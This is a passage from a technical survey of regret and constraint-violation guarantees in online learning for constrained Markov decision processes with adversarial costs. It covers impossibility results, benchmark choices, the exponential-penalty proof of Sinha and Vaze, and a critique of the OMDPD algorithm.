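All these bounds grow with the number of states. Linear CMDPs avoid this by assuming that costs, rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a limited number of known features. *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) allows adversarial rewards with full feedback and stochastic costs with bandit feedback. Its regret and weak violation are of order K^(3/4), regardless of the number of states. The rate is slower because the algorithm regularly mixes a little random action into the policy, which keeps the weight it puts on cost under control but makes the possible policies more varied and their values harder to estimate uniformly. For stochastic rewards, *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (2024) achieves regret and strong violation of order √K without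 estimating a transition model, though Müller and colleagues note that its algorithm takes exponential time. Triple-Q, another model-free method, has regret of order K^(4/5) and zero weak violation, as Kitamura and colleagues report. All of these methods rely on the costs having a fixed mean.

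## Why can no learner keep up with the best policy that is safe only on average?

The best policy that is safe on average may exceed the limit for a long time and make up for it later. A learner that copies such a policy ends up with a large violation if later episodes don't have constraint costs low enough to offset the excess. If those low-cost episodes do come, a learner that didn't copy the policy ends up with large regret. This is true even when the learner knows the transitions and sees every cost function in full, and an example with a single state is enough to prove it.

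### Two worlds with the same first half

Suppose each episode has one step. A safe action always has reward 0 and cost 0. A risky action has the following rewards and costs.

| Episodes | Reward | Cost in world I | Cost in world II |
|---|---|---|---|
| First K/2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Last K/2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

In world I, a policy that always takes the risky action has a total cost of K/2 in the first half and −K/2 in the second. Its average cost is therefore 0, so it is the average benchmark, and it earns K/2. In world II, the risky action always costs 1, so the only policy that is safe on average is to always take the safe action, and the benchmark earns 0.

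Let m be the expected number of times the learner takes the risky action in the first half. Everything it observes in that half is the same in both worlds, so m is the same too. The second half offers no reward in either world, and in world II no cost is negative, so nothing can offset the first m. Therefore

regret in world I = K/2 − m, and violation in world II ≥ m.

The two add up to at least K/2, so one of them is at least K/4. For K = 1,000 the options look like this:

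| Risky actions in the first half (m) | Regret in world I | Violation in world II |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | at least 0 |
| 250 | 250 | at least 250 |
| 500 | 0 | at least 500 |

With a million episodes, the larger of the two is at least 250,000, still 0.25 per episode. The calculation is the same even if the learner knows in advance that one of these two worlds will occur, and even if it can randomise.

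The result already covers weak violation, the more lenient of the two measures, because nothing in world II can offset the cost.

Seeing the current rewards and costs before acting would not help the learner tell which world it is in during the first half, because they are the same in both. Anderson, Iosifidis and Leith (2022), in *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning*, prove that the impossibility holds even with this advance knowledge for online convex optimisation, again with weak violation. Their learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the opponent has two moves. The first gives reward 2x at cost 2x − 1, and the second gives reward x at cost −1. The opponent repeats the first move until the learner's average choice drops below 3/4, then plays the second move for equally many rounds, and starts again.

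At the end of each cycle, always choosing x = 1 would have been safe on average and would have earned much more than the learner did. If the learner's average stays above 3/4, the opponent repeats its first move forever and the violation grows linearly instead. Either way, the regret or the violation is at least t/8 at infinitely many rounds t. The opponent looks only at past choices, so it could announce each move before the learner acts. Unlike the two-world example, this one doesn't depend on a number of episodes fixed in advance.

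### The theorem of Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu

The opponent's pattern of play comes from the original result in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009), which studies a repeated game between a decision maker and Nature, each with finitely many actions. Both choose at the same time, and the decision maker then sees Nature's choice. If the decision maker plays a and Nature plays b, the expected reward is R(a, b) and the expected cost is C(a, b). A CMDP with known transitions and full feedback is such a game if the adversary chooses from finitely many pairs of reward and cost functions. The decision maker's actions are the deterministic policies, and Nature's actions are these pairs.

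Let q(b) be the share of rounds so far in which Nature played b. The reward-in-hindsight is

r\*(q) = max over p of Σ p(a) q(b) R(a, b), subject to Σ p(a) q(b) C(a, b) ≤ 0,

where p is a fixed probability distribution over the decision maker's actions. This is the reward per episode of the average benchmark. It depends on how often each of Nature's actions occurred but not on their order.

Mannor and colleagues call a function r(q) attainable if the decision maker has a strategy that achieves two things with probability 1, whatever Nature does. In the long run its average cost is at most 0, and any shortfall of its average reward below r(q) vanishes. They assume that for every q some p meets the limit, since otherwise Nature could make the constraint impossible to satisfy. Under that assumption they prove the following:

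- The reward-in-hindsight r\* is not attainable in general.
- Its closed convex hull, a function that is never higher than r\*, is always attainable.
- If there is only one constraint, no continuous attainable function is higher than this hull at any q.

The first statement includes "in general" because r\* is attainable in some games. If Nature affects only the rewards, the set of safe p is the same for every q, so r\* is a maximum of linear functions of q. It is therefore convex and equals its own convex hull. That is why adversarial rewards did so little harm when costs came from a fixed distribution. r\* is also attainable if Nature alone determines the costs, so the impossibility arises only when costs depend on both players.

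In the counterexample, the decision maker and Nature have two actions each. When Nature has played its two actions equally often, r\* is 1. But unless the decision maker breaks the limit, Nature can return to that equal split infinitely often with the decision maker's average reward at 7/8 or less. The convex hull of r\* at that split is 1/2.

### The convex hull as the worst order of events

The convex hull of r\* is the largest convex function that lies nowhere above it. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, give a helpful reading of it as the most adversarial ordering of the data. Split the episodes into consecutive blocks, each with its own mix of Nature's actions. In each block, take the reward of the best policy that is safe on average within that block, and add these up. The hull is the lowest total that any such split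 can produce:

hull(q) = min Σⱼ ρⱼ r\*(qⱼ), subject to Σⱼ ρⱼ qⱼ = q,

where ρⱼ is the share of episodes in block j and qⱼ is the mix within it. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, and the closed hull may be lower still at the edges.)

In world I, the reward-in-hindsight is 0.5 per episode. If we treat each half as a block, the best safe policy gets zero reward in the first block, because the risky action always costs 1, and zero in the second, because no reward is available. The hull is therefore 0, and a learner that always plays the safe action attains it. The positive part of the theorem gives no useful guarantee here.

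The delivery robot does better. Suppose again that the crowded lobby sometimes contains only luggage, and let s be the share of episodes in which it contains people. If the robot takes the hall and drives fast in the crowded lobby with probability y, its average cost is 0.5sy − 0.1 and its reward is 1.5 + 0.5y. For s = 0.5, the average benchmark earns 1.7. No split into blocks gives a lower total, so the hull is also 1.7, and the robot can match the average benchmark in this case even though the costs are adversarial.

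For s = 0.2, the average benchmark always drives fast and earns 2 per episode, but the hull is only 1.875. In the worst order, all the episodes with people come in the first half, where they make up 40% of episodes and the best safe policy earns 1.75 per episode. The second half then has only luggage, and the reward is 2 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, the hull gives a guarantee of 1,875 instead of 2,000, apart from learning errors. To earn the full 2,000, the robot would have to accumulate a violation of 50 in the first half and rely on there being no people in the second.

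Mannor and colleagues attain the hull with calibrated forecasts. Before each episode, the learner forecasts the probabilities of Nature's actions and plays the best policy that is safe on average under the forecast. Forecasts are calibrated if the actual frequencies match them, as when it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast 30% chance of rain. Among the episodes with forecast qⱼ, the learner's average cost is then at most 0 and its average reward is r\*(qⱼ). Grouping the episodes by forecast is one way of splitting them, and the hull is the minimum over all splits, so the learner earns at least the hull.

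To show that a learner can't do better than the hull with one constraint, Mannor and colleagues let Nature choose the order of the blocks. Nature starts with the block in which an extra unit of cost would add the most reward and ends with the one in which it would add the least. The learner would gain most by exceeding the cost limit early and staying below it later. But the game has no fixed end, so the learner's average cost can't be far above the limit when each block ends. It could stay below the limit early and exceed it later, but by then extra cost adds less reward. With several constraints the blocks may have no such order, and Mannor and colleagues left open whether the hull is still the best a learner can guarantee.

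Gibbs and colleagues show that the restriction to continuous functions is unnecessary and can make the ceiling look much too low. In their problem, a program decides which of an AI system's decisions an expert should check, and at most a fraction α of the errors may go unchecked. Under the closed hull, the program can skip only a fraction α of the checks, which it could do by choosing at random. Under the hull without closure, it can also skip every decision whose confidence score is higher than that of any error. Gibbs and colleagues give an algorithm that attains this.

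Attaining the hull is harder in practice than in theory. In 2009, the best general bound on the average error after t rounds was of order t^(−1/3), or K^(2/3) in total. It came without an efficient procedure for choosing actions, and the known methods for approximately calibrated forecasts needed exponential time per round. According to Gibbs and colleagues, researchers have also used the weaker every-episode benchmark partly because efficient algorithms for the hull are hard to find.

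### What changes under the every-episode benchmark

The two-world example depends on the policy that always takes the risky action. The every-episode benchmark excludes this policy, and any other that takes the risky action with positive probability, because they exceed the limit in the first episode. Only the safe policy remains, with reward 0 in both worlds, so a learner that always plays safe has no regret and no violation. In world I with K = 1,000 it still earns 500 less than it could have, but the weaker benchmark doesn't count that loss as regret.

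Requiring the benchmark policy to meet the limit in every episode removes the difficulty in general. Under the average benchmark, low-cost episodes late in the run can make a policy eligible even if it looked unlikely to qualify halfway through. Under the every-episode benchmark, a policy that exceeds the limit once is permanently ineligible, so the learner can discard it. The benchmark policy is never eliminated, and standard methods for adversarial rewards can keep up with any policy that remains, as *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) notes. The learner still sees each cost function only after acting, so it can't avoid violations entirely, but it can keep both regret and violation sublinear.

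The every-episode benchmark is never higher than the hull. A policy that is safe in every episode is also safe on average within every block, so the best policy that is safe on average within a block does at least as well there. The hull and the every-episode benchmark are equal in the auditing problem of Gibbs and colleagues. For the robot with s = 0.5, however, the hull is 1.7 and the every-episode benchmark is 1.6, so switching to the every-episode benchmark gives up more than the theorem requires.

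It is still the standard benchmark for adversarial constraints in online convex optimisation, as *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (2026) notes. The main alternative is to keep the benchmark that is safe only on average and accept a fraction of its reward, as Stradi and colleagues do for CMDPs.

### Which benchmark suits which use

The average benchmark makes the most sense when only the total matters. Mannor and colleagues mention a wireless transmitter that must limit its average power consumption, and a processor that saves energy by sleeping but must limit how often it delays the user. Castiglioni and Celli (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, apply the benchmark to advertisers who want a minimum return on what they spend. An advertiser has no reason to demand that return from each auction if the campaign achieves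 it overall.

For such uses, the every-episode benchmark can be very low. Suppose a bidding program may spend an average of 100 a day. Entering every auction costs 80 on nine days out of ten and 250 on the tenth, or 97 on average, so the program can afford to enter them all. A fixed policy that must stay within 100 every day can enter each auction with a probability of at most 0.4, because it has to use the same probability on the days when entering them all costs 250. If the auctions are worth the same each day, the every-episode benchmark earns 40% of what the average benchmark earns. With these two kinds of day, the convex hull comes to about 92%. Most of the gap between 40% and 100% therefore comes from the choice of benchmark, not from the impossibility theorem.

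A strict budget complicates the problem because the learner must stop when the money runs out. *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* recounts an example called "spend or save". The learner has a budget of K/2, and each purchase costs 1. A purchase is worth 1/2 in the first half and either 0 or 1 in the second. If the second half is worthless, the best policy buys every time until the budget is gone and earns K/4. If the second half is good, the best policy buys half of the time throughout and earns 3K/8. A learner that spends m in the first half falls short by K/4 − m/2 in the first case and by at least m/2 − K/8 in the second. The two shortfalls add up to at least K/8, so the larger one is at least K/16, or about 63 for K = 1,000.

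The stopping rule reconciles this with the theorem, by which r\* should be attainable because the cost of buying never changes. The rule lets the benchmark do all its spending in the first half, which no single mixture played throughout could do within the budget.

The every-episode benchmark works best when each period has its own limit. Suppose a permit caps the pollutants a factory discharges into a river each day. A policy that discharges twice the cap on Mondays and nothing on Tuesdays may be more profitable, but it is illegal. A law-abiding operator could never have earned the extra profit, so it makes little sense to count it as regret. The average benchmark can also do well by luck. In world I, always taking the risky action was right only because costs turned out to be low in the second half, which nobody could have known in the first half.

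Many real limits fall between these two cases. A company may not care about daily spending but want its accounts to balance every month. For a benchmark that must be safe on average over every window of W episodes, *A New Benchmark* reports a 2019 result by Liakopoulos and colleagues in online convex optimisation, with regret and violation of order W^(1/3)K^(2/3). For W = 7 and a million episodes, this is about 0.02 per episode, ignoring constants. If costs alternate between +1 and −1, a window of two episodes makes the risky policy eligible again. But if W grows in proportion to K, the bound becomes linear in K, as it must by the impossibility theorem.

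For budgets, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, replace the windows with a spending schedule. They compare the learner with a finite set of strategies whose cumulative spending never strays more than D from the schedule. With full feedback and a bounded ratio of reward to cost, the learner's regret is of order D + √K, up to a factor that depends on the number of strategies, and they prove that this is optimal up to constants. If the schedule is 1/2 per round, a strategy that spends 1 in every second round has D = 1/2, although it exceeds the schedule in half of the rounds and the every-round benchmark would exclude it. A strategy that spends the whole budget in the first half has D = K/4, and the bound is again linear in K. If the learner sees the current rewards and costs before acting and can divide its spending freely among the options,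 the √K term disappears because the learner no longer has to learn which strategy is best, but D remains because the learner still does not know the future.

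## How are both guarantees reached against a policy that is safe in every episode?

The learner applies a penalty per unit of violation that rises with the total amount by which it has exceeded the limit so far. It then maximises reward minus the penalised violation with a standard method for adversarial problems. If at least one policy is safe in every episode, this keeps regret at order √K and strong violation at order √K log K, even if no policy has any slack. Sinha and Vaze proved this for problems without states in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2024). Their proof carries over to CMDPs with almost no changes if the learner knows the transitions and sees all rewards and costs after each episode. Unknown transitions add an estimation error, which also grows as √K.

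### Turning a CMDP into a problem without states

In online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point from a convex set in each round. It then sees a convex loss function and a convex constraint function, and incurs their values at that point. A CMDP with known transitions has this form. The convex set is the polytope of occupancy measures, the loss at q is −rₖ·q, and the constraint function is dₖ·q. The states and transitions affect the problem only through the shape of the polytope.

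The bounds depend on D, the largest distance between two points of the polytope, and G, the largest length of a reward or cost vector. At each step, an occupancy measure is a probability distribution over state-action pairs, and the squared distance between two such distributions is at most 2. Summing over H steps gives D ≤ √(2H). If there are S states and A actions at each step and all rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the vectors have SAH entries, so G ≤ √(SAH) and GD ≤ H√(2SA).

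The learner needs to know the transitions to calculate the polytope and its own expected cost dₖ·qₖ.

### A price that never falls

To keep the formulas short, measure rewards and costs in units of 2GD. Every reward or cost vector then has length at most 1/(2D), and two policies can differ by at most 1/2 in one episode's reward. Let Q be the running total of the learner's positive costs, starting at 0, and let

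Φ(Q) = exp(λQ) − 1, with λ = 1/(2√K).

The price of violation is the derivative Φ′(Q) = λ exp(λQ). After each episode k, the learner does the following.

1. It looks at rₖ and dₖ and adds [dₖ·qₖ]⁺ to the running total, which becomes Qₖ.
2. It forms the surrogate loss fₖ(q) = −rₖ·q + Φ′(Qₖ)[dₖ·q]⁺.
3. It calculates the gradient of fₖ at qₖ. This is −rₖ + Φ′(Qₖ)dₖ if the episode's expected cost was positive, and −rₖ otherwise.
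4. It takes a step against the gradient and moves to the nearest point of the polytope, which is qₖ₊₁.

The learner never has to list the policies that past episodes ruled out or solve a problem with all past constraints. Finding the nearest point is easy in a box or a simplex, but for occupancy measures it means solving a quadratic program with SAH variables.

### The proof

The function Φ is convex, so its increase in one episode is at most its final slope times the increase in Q:

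Φ(Qₖ) − Φ(Qₖ₋₁) ≤ Φ′(Qₖ)[dₖ·qₖ]⁺.

Let q\* be the every-episode benchmark. Adding the regret of episode k, rₖ·q\* − rₖ·qₖ, to both sides makes the right side fₖ(qₖ) + rₖ·q\*.

**The next step is the only one that needs the every-episode benchmark.** Because dₖ·q\* ≤ 0 in every episode, the positive part [dₖ·q\*]⁺ is always 0. The benchmark pays no penalty however high the price is, so fₖ(q\*) = −rₖ·q\*. Hence

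Φ(Qₖ) − Φ(Qₖ₋₁) + rₖ·q\* − rₖ·qₖ ≤ fₖ(qₖ) − fₖ(q\*).

Summing over all episodes gives

Φ(Q_K) + regret ≤ Σₖ (fₖ(qₖ) − fₖ(q\*)).

The right side is the learner's regret on the surrogate losses, a problem with no constraint.

For a benchmark that is safe only on average, the right side would gain the term Σₖ Φ′(Qₖ)[dₖ·q\*]⁺. In the two-world example, the benchmark's cost is +1 in each of the first K/2 episodes, and the low costs afterwards do not reduce this sum. Using the costs themselves instead of their positive parts would not fix the proof either, because the weight Φ′(Qₖ) changes between episodes, so the weighted sum can be large even if the costs average 0.

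It remains to bound the surrogate regret. Write ∇ₖ for the gradient and η for the step size. One gradient step changes the squared distance to q\* by at most

−2η ∇ₖ·(qₖ − q\*) + η²‖∇ₖ‖²,

and moving to the nearest point of the polytope can only reduce the distance further. The surrogate loss is convex, so ∇ₖ·(qₖ − q\*) is at least fₖ(qₖ) − fₖ(q\*). Adding up the episodes shows that the surrogate regret is at most D²/(2η) + (η/2)Σₖ‖∇ₖ‖². The best fixed η makes this D√(Σₖ‖∇ₖ‖²). The learner doesn't know future gradients, but it can set η from the gradients so far, which costs only a factor of √2. This adaptive version matters because nobody knows in advance how high the price will go.

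In the chosen units, the length of ∇ₖ is at most (1 + Φ′(Qₖ))/(2D). Since the price never falls, the final price is the highest. The surrogate regret is therefore at most √K(1 + Φ′(Q_K)), and

exp(λQ_K) − 1 + regret ≤ √K + λ√K exp(λQ_K).

With λ = 1/(2√K), the last term is half of the first, so

regret ≤ √K + 1 − ½ exp(λQ_K).

Dropping the last term of this inequality bounds the regret by √K + 1. The inequality also bounds the violation, because the learner can beat the benchmark by at most 1/2 per episode, so the regret is at least −K/2. Substituting this lower bound and rearranging gives exp(λQ_K) ≤ K + 2√K + 2, and taking logarithms gives Q_K ≤ 2√K ln(K + 2√K + 2).

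Back in the original units, and with a slightly larger logarithm, this is the theorem of Sinha and Vaze:

regret ≤ 2GD(√K + 1), strong violation ≤ 4GD√K ln(4K + 2).

The parameter λ depends on K. If K is unknown, the learner can guess its value, then double the guess and restart whenever K turns out to be larger.

### Why the penalty is exponential

The surrogate regret is proportional to the penalty's derivative, so the proof requires a penalty that grows at least as fast as √K times that derivative. An exponential penalty meets this requirement for every Q because it is proportional to its derivative.

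A quadratic penalty does not. Take Φ(Q) = Q² and give rewards a weight V. The same steps lead to

Q² + V · regret ≤ √K(V + 2Q).

The difference 2√K·Q − Q² is at most K, so regret is at most √K + K/V, and keeping it at order √K requires V of order √K. But the learner may beat the benchmark by K/2 in total, in which case the bound allows Q² of order VK = K^(3/2), and so a violation of order K^(3/4). This was the best known rate without Slater's condition before 2024. Sinha and Vaze credit it to Guo and colleagues (2022), whose method also requires solving a convex optimisation problem in every round.

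Neely and Yu obtained √K bounds on both regret and violation in 2017, but they assumed Slater's condition, and their bounds grow as the margin ρ shrinks. Liakopoulos and colleagues suggested in 2019 that this assumption explained why their method could not match the result. The exponential penalty shows that the assumption is unnecessary.

Some problems have no margin by construction. Sinha and Vaze train a small neural network to detect credit card fraud, under the constraint that it recognise every fraudulent transaction with near certainty. The constraint function measures how far the network falls short, so it is never negative and no setting of the network can satisfy the constraint with a margin. The data contain 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, was about 0.92. The violation grew sublinearly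 in the run they plot. However, the theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because neural networks make the losses non-convex.

### What the bounds mean for the robot

For the delivery robot, D is at most 2 and G is √3, the length of the reward vector, so 2GD is at most about 6.9. Suppose the adversary chooses the same costs in every episode. The reckless policy has the highest expected cost, 0.4.

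| Episodes K | Regret bound | Violation bound | Largest possible violation | Reckless episodes before the price reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 | 14,700 | 4,000 | all |
| 1,000,000 | 6,900 | 211,000 | 400,000 | 263,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 69,000 | 2,740,000 | 40,000,000 | 3,430,000 |

The penalty on violation explains the last column. In a run of a million episodes, the penalty starts at λ = 0.0005. As before, driving fast in the crowd is the better choice as long as the penalty is below 1, so the robot moves to the reckless policy within a few episodes and stays there for more than a quarter of the run. By then its violation is about 105,000, half of what the bound allows. A larger λ would raise the penalty sooner, but the proof fails once λ reaches 1/√K.

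After the multiplier passes 1, the robot settles close to the best safe policy. The multiplier applies only to the positive part of the cost, so the robot is penalized for going above the limit but not rewarded for going below it. The surrogate loss is smallest exactly at the limit, where the robot drives fast in the crowd with probability 0.2. The primal-dual methods that apply the multiplier to the whole cost also reward the robot for staying below the limit, which is why they oscillate. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* also replaces costs with their positive parts to turn a weak guarantee into a strong one.

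### OMDPD: learning the transitions as well

In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhu and colleagues applied this argument to CMDPs with unknown transitions, using an algorithm called Optimistic Mirror Descent Primal-Dual (OMDPD). "Anytime" in the paper's title refers to a constraint that applies in every episode, but the algorithm still needs to know K.

OMDPD keeps a confidence interval for every transition probability. If n visits to a state-action pair led to a given next state in a fraction p̂ of cases, the half-width of the interval is

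2√(p̂(1 − p̂)L/n) + 14L/(3n),

where L is the logarithm of 6SAHK/δ. Suppose the robot is planning for a million episodes and has taken the hall 10,000 times, finding a crowd half of the time. With δ = 0.05, it then knows that the true probability of a crowd lies between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Like OptCMDP, OMDPD then uses the set of occupancy measures of all policies under all transition kernels within the intervals. With high probability, this set contains the benchmark's occupancy measure. OMDPD also uses optimistic estimates of the rewards, but it doesn't estimate adversarial costs because it receives the whole vector dₖ after the episode.

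The running total and the exponential price are the same as before, apart from constants. (In the paper, the running total is the dual variable λₖ.) What changes is the update, which has two steps:

1. From an auxiliary point q̂ₖ, the learner takes a step against the gradient it has just observed, and obtains q̂ₖ₊₁.
2. From q̂ₖ₊₁, it takes a second step against a prediction of the next gradient, for which it uses the last one. The result is qₖ₊₁, which determines the next policy.

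The second step makes the method "optimistic" in a sense unrelated to optimistic estimates. If the prediction is good, the learner adapts to the next loss function before it arrives. The surrogate regret then depends on how much the gradient changes between episodes rather than on its size. "Mirror descent" means that the learner may measure its steps with a general divergence instead of the ordinary squared distance.

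### The theorem and its assumptions

With high probability, OMDPD has

regret ≤ Õ(√(NSAH³K) + S²AH³ + √C·√(SAHK) + SAH),

strong violation ≤ Õ(√(NSAH³K) + S²AH³ + √C·√(SAHK)),

where N is the largest number of possible next states and C is the largest divergence between two points of the set. With half the squared distance as the divergence, C is at most H, and the third term becomes H√(SAK). This is the cost of facing an adversary, and it matches the bound for known transitions up to constants and logarithms. The first two terms are the cost of not knowing the transitions (and, for regret, the mean rewards). The first is larger than the third by a factor of √(NH), so for adversarial costs, as for stochastic ones, most of the bound comes from the transitions.

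The first term is also smaller by a factor of √H than the corresponding term in Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta. Their proof assumes the largest possible uncertainty at each step separately. Zhu and colleagues instead use the fact that the variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the episode's total, which is at most of order H² because the total lies between −H and H.

With ten states, five actions, ten steps and N = 10, the violation bound is about 778√K + 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest possible violation over K episodes is 10K, and the bound falls below this after about 71,000 episodes. Including the constants makes the wait much longer. The appendix gives explicit constants for the part of the bound that comes from the price, and with δ = 0.05 that part alone exceeds the largest possible violation until about 1.6 billion episodes.

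The theorem doesn't need Slater's condition or a known safe policy. Zhu and colleagues point out that this matters more for adversarial costs, because the adversary can make the margin arbitrarily small. For stochastic costs, the gain is smaller than their comparison table suggests. The table lists Efroni and colleagues only with a weak guarantee that requires Slater's condition, but their OptCMDP algorithm has a strong √K guarantee without it.

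Three assumptions do remain:

- Some policy is safe in every one of the K episodes.
- The learner sees the complete cost vector after each episode.
- Rewards come from a fixed distribution.

The third assumption is easy to miss because the list of contributions also mentions adversarial rewards. But the formal definition of regret uses the mean reward function, which the algorithm estimates by averaging the rewards along its own paths. If an adversary chose the rewards, this average could not be used to predict rewards in the next episode. The argument for known transitions allows adversarial rewards because the learner sees each reward function in full.

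The final regret bound in the appendix contains one more term, of order SAH√K, which the theorem correctly omits. The term accounts for how far the benchmark's true reward might exceed its optimistic estimate, but with high probability the estimates are never below the true means.

### Does the proof need the quadratic term?

As printed, the surrogate loss of OMDPD has an additional term:

fₖ(q) = α(−r̃ₖ·q + Φ′(λₖ)[dₖ·q]⁺) − ½‖q − qₖ‖²,

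where r̃ₖ is the optimistic reward estimate and α is a scaling constant. The learner minimises this function, and subtracting a squared distance makes it non-convex. The appendix nevertheless calls it strongly convex, which would require a plus sign. This is more than a slip in one line of the preprint, since the conference slides of Zhu and colleagues have the same minus sign.

Convexity matters because the proof bounds fₖ(qₖ) − fₖ(q\*) by ∇ₖ·(qₖ − q\*). With the minus sign, this bound can fail by ½‖q\* − qₖ‖² in each episode, and the total error could grow linearly with the number of episodes. But an earlier step, which shows that the growth of the penalty plus the regret is at most fₖ(qₖ) − fₖ(q\*), drops a term of ½‖q\* − qₖ‖² from the left-hand side. Keeping that term cancels the error.

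The simplest repair is to delete the quadratic term. Its gradient at qₖ is zero, so ∇ₖ doesn't change, and the rest of fₖ is convex. The learner should then use the previous gradient itself as its prediction, as the proof assumes. The printed algorithm instead evaluates the gradient at q̂ₖ₊₁, where the quadratic term would change it. With these two changes the proof still holds, so the theorem doesn't depend on the quadratic term.

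### When regret stays constant

If the reward function is fixed, and the learner knows both it and the transitions, the regret of OMDPD is bounded by a constant independent of K. A fixed reward adds almost nothing to the surrogate regret, because only changes in the gradient count, whereas in plain gradient descent it would add √K. The remaining changes come from the costs and all have the price as a factor, so with a suitable exponent the exponential penalty offsets them entirely.

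Zhu and colleagues write this out in their appendix only for a cost function that is also fixed. The argument also works for adversarial costs if the exponent is smaller, because changing costs affect only the terms that the penalty absorbs. The violation is still of order √K log K. Adversarial costs need not cause regret here because the learner can begin with the most rewarding policy and give it up only as violations accumulate, so its early gains offset later mistakes.

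When the learner must estimate the transitions, the term √(NSAH³K) returns and the regret bound is of order √K again.

### A simulation that can't test the theorem

Zhu and colleagues also tested OMDPD on a random CMDP with 5 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, over 3,000 episodes. They drew the rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and set the limit on expected total cost to 0. In the adversarial version, they drew new costs in each episode from the values −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. They plot the cumulative violation and report that it grows sublinearly, in line with the √K bound.

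The theorem requires a policy that is safe in every episode, but one almost certainly doesn't exist in this environment. The seven values are symmetric around 0, so any given policy is safe in a given episode with probability at most 4/7, and in all 3,000 episodes with probability below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰. Even across all policies, the chance that at least one is safe in every episode is negligible.

A second problem is that the learner must choose its policy before the costs are drawn, and each draw is independent of everything earlier, so there is nothing about the costs to learn. If each state-action pair gets its own value at each step, the learner does best by spreading its visits evenly, which still gives an expected positive cost of about 0.15 per episode, or 440 over the run. If a single value applies to the whole episode, every policy incurs the same cost, and the expected total is about 3,900.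 Expected strong violation grows linearly for every learner in both cases, so strong violation in the environment as described would almost never produce a sublinear curve.

Weak violation would instead be a sum of independent costs that are symmetric around 0. Such a sum is a random walk, and its typical size grows as √K even if the learner ignores all its data. The plot may show this kind of growth, or the actual costs may have differed from the description. A proper test would need costs that change but leave at least one policy safe, which could be done by fixing the cost of one action in each state at 0.

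Sinha and Vaze have results for problems where no point is safe in every round, but only when there are no rewards. They measure violation by the largest sum of costs over any run of consecutive rounds, so negative costs can offset positive ones within the run. If some point is safe on average over every window of W rounds, their algorithm's violation is of order √(WK), or W if that is larger. For weekly windows and a million rounds, this is about 2,600. If even the best fixed point has a violation of P by the same measure, the algorithm's violation is of order P^(1/3)K^(2/3) + √K. These bounds use a quadratic penalty on the costs themselves, since taking positive parts would discard the offsetting that the assumption relies on.

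### Adversarial rewards and large state spaces

In October 2026, three of the five people behind OMDPD removed both the assumption of stochastic rewards and the dependence on the number of states. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, study linear CMDPs with F known features. Both rewards and costs may be adversarial, and the learner has full feedback on both. Regret and strong violation are at most

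Õ(√(F³H⁴K) + √(FH⁵K) + F³H⁴),

again without Slater's condition. The earlier algorithm by Yu, Bae and Lee, which random mixing slowed to K^(3/4), also needed a margin and could handle only stochastic costs.

The earlier algorithm needed the mixing because its proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policies, which is infinite if one policy never takes an action that the other does. The new algorithm chooses each policy by minimising the sum of recent surrogate losses plus a term that favours randomness. Its regret depends on the logarithm of the number of actions and not on the largest divergence, so the algorithm doesn't need the mixing.

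The learner also updates the running total differently. After each episode, it adds the positive part of the estimated cost and subtracts a small amount that is larger when the current price is high relative to earlier prices. The subtractions total only about √K, so they hardly affect the violation bound. But when multiplied by the prices, they total about as much as the learning error in the surrogate regret, and cancel it. In the proof for known transitions, the exponential penalty alone had to offset this error.

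An exponential constraint multiplier causes a further difficulty in large state spaces, because it could in principle become exponentially large in K, and the variety of policies the learner might play grows with the multiplier's range. Yu and colleagues therefore cap the multiplier at K⁸ and prove that, with high probability, the learner never reaches the cap.

How much the new bound helps depends on the features. With ten features and ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it becomes informative after about 1.5 million episodes, whatever the number of states. With 1,000 states, five actions and N = 10, the bound for OMDPD becomes informative only after about 520 million episodes, but with ten states it is much better than the new bound. The linear algorithm's running time is also independent of the number of states, but it grows as K² because every update reuses the data from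 all earlier episodes.

Full feedback is a strong requirement for a robot, because after each trip it would have to learn what every action it did not take would have cost. *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies Sinha and Vaze's reduction to learners that see only the costs along their own path.

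## What is lost when the learner sees only the costs of its own actions?

The learner loses its guarantee on strong violation. With adversarial costs and bandit feedback, no learner can keep both regret against the every-episode benchmark and strong violation sublinear. An example with one state and three actions proves this, even when a safe policy satisfies the constraints by a large margin. The learner can still control violation measures that let safe episodes offset unsafe ones.

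*Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Srinjoy Roy and Swagatam Das, appears to contradict this. Its abstract states Õ(√K) bounds on regret and strong violation under bandit feedback. That combination is impossible under the definitions used so far, so the result can hold only if the paper defines something differently or gives the learner more information.

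### Why rewards are easier than costs

Bandit feedback on rewards does little harm because regret depends only on totals. Suppose the learner takes an action with probability 0.2. If it takes the action and sees a reward r, it records r/0.2 = 5r, and otherwise it records 0. The average record is 0.2 × 5r = r. Any single record is far off, but the errors cancel over many episodes. The same method works for weak violation, which is also a plain sum.

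To compute strong violation, the learner has to take the positive part of dₖ·qₖ in each episode before summing over episodes. But dₖ·qₖ combines the costs of all the actions the policy might have taken, and the learner saw only the costs of those it took. It can't observe the missing costs later, because by then the adversary has changed them.

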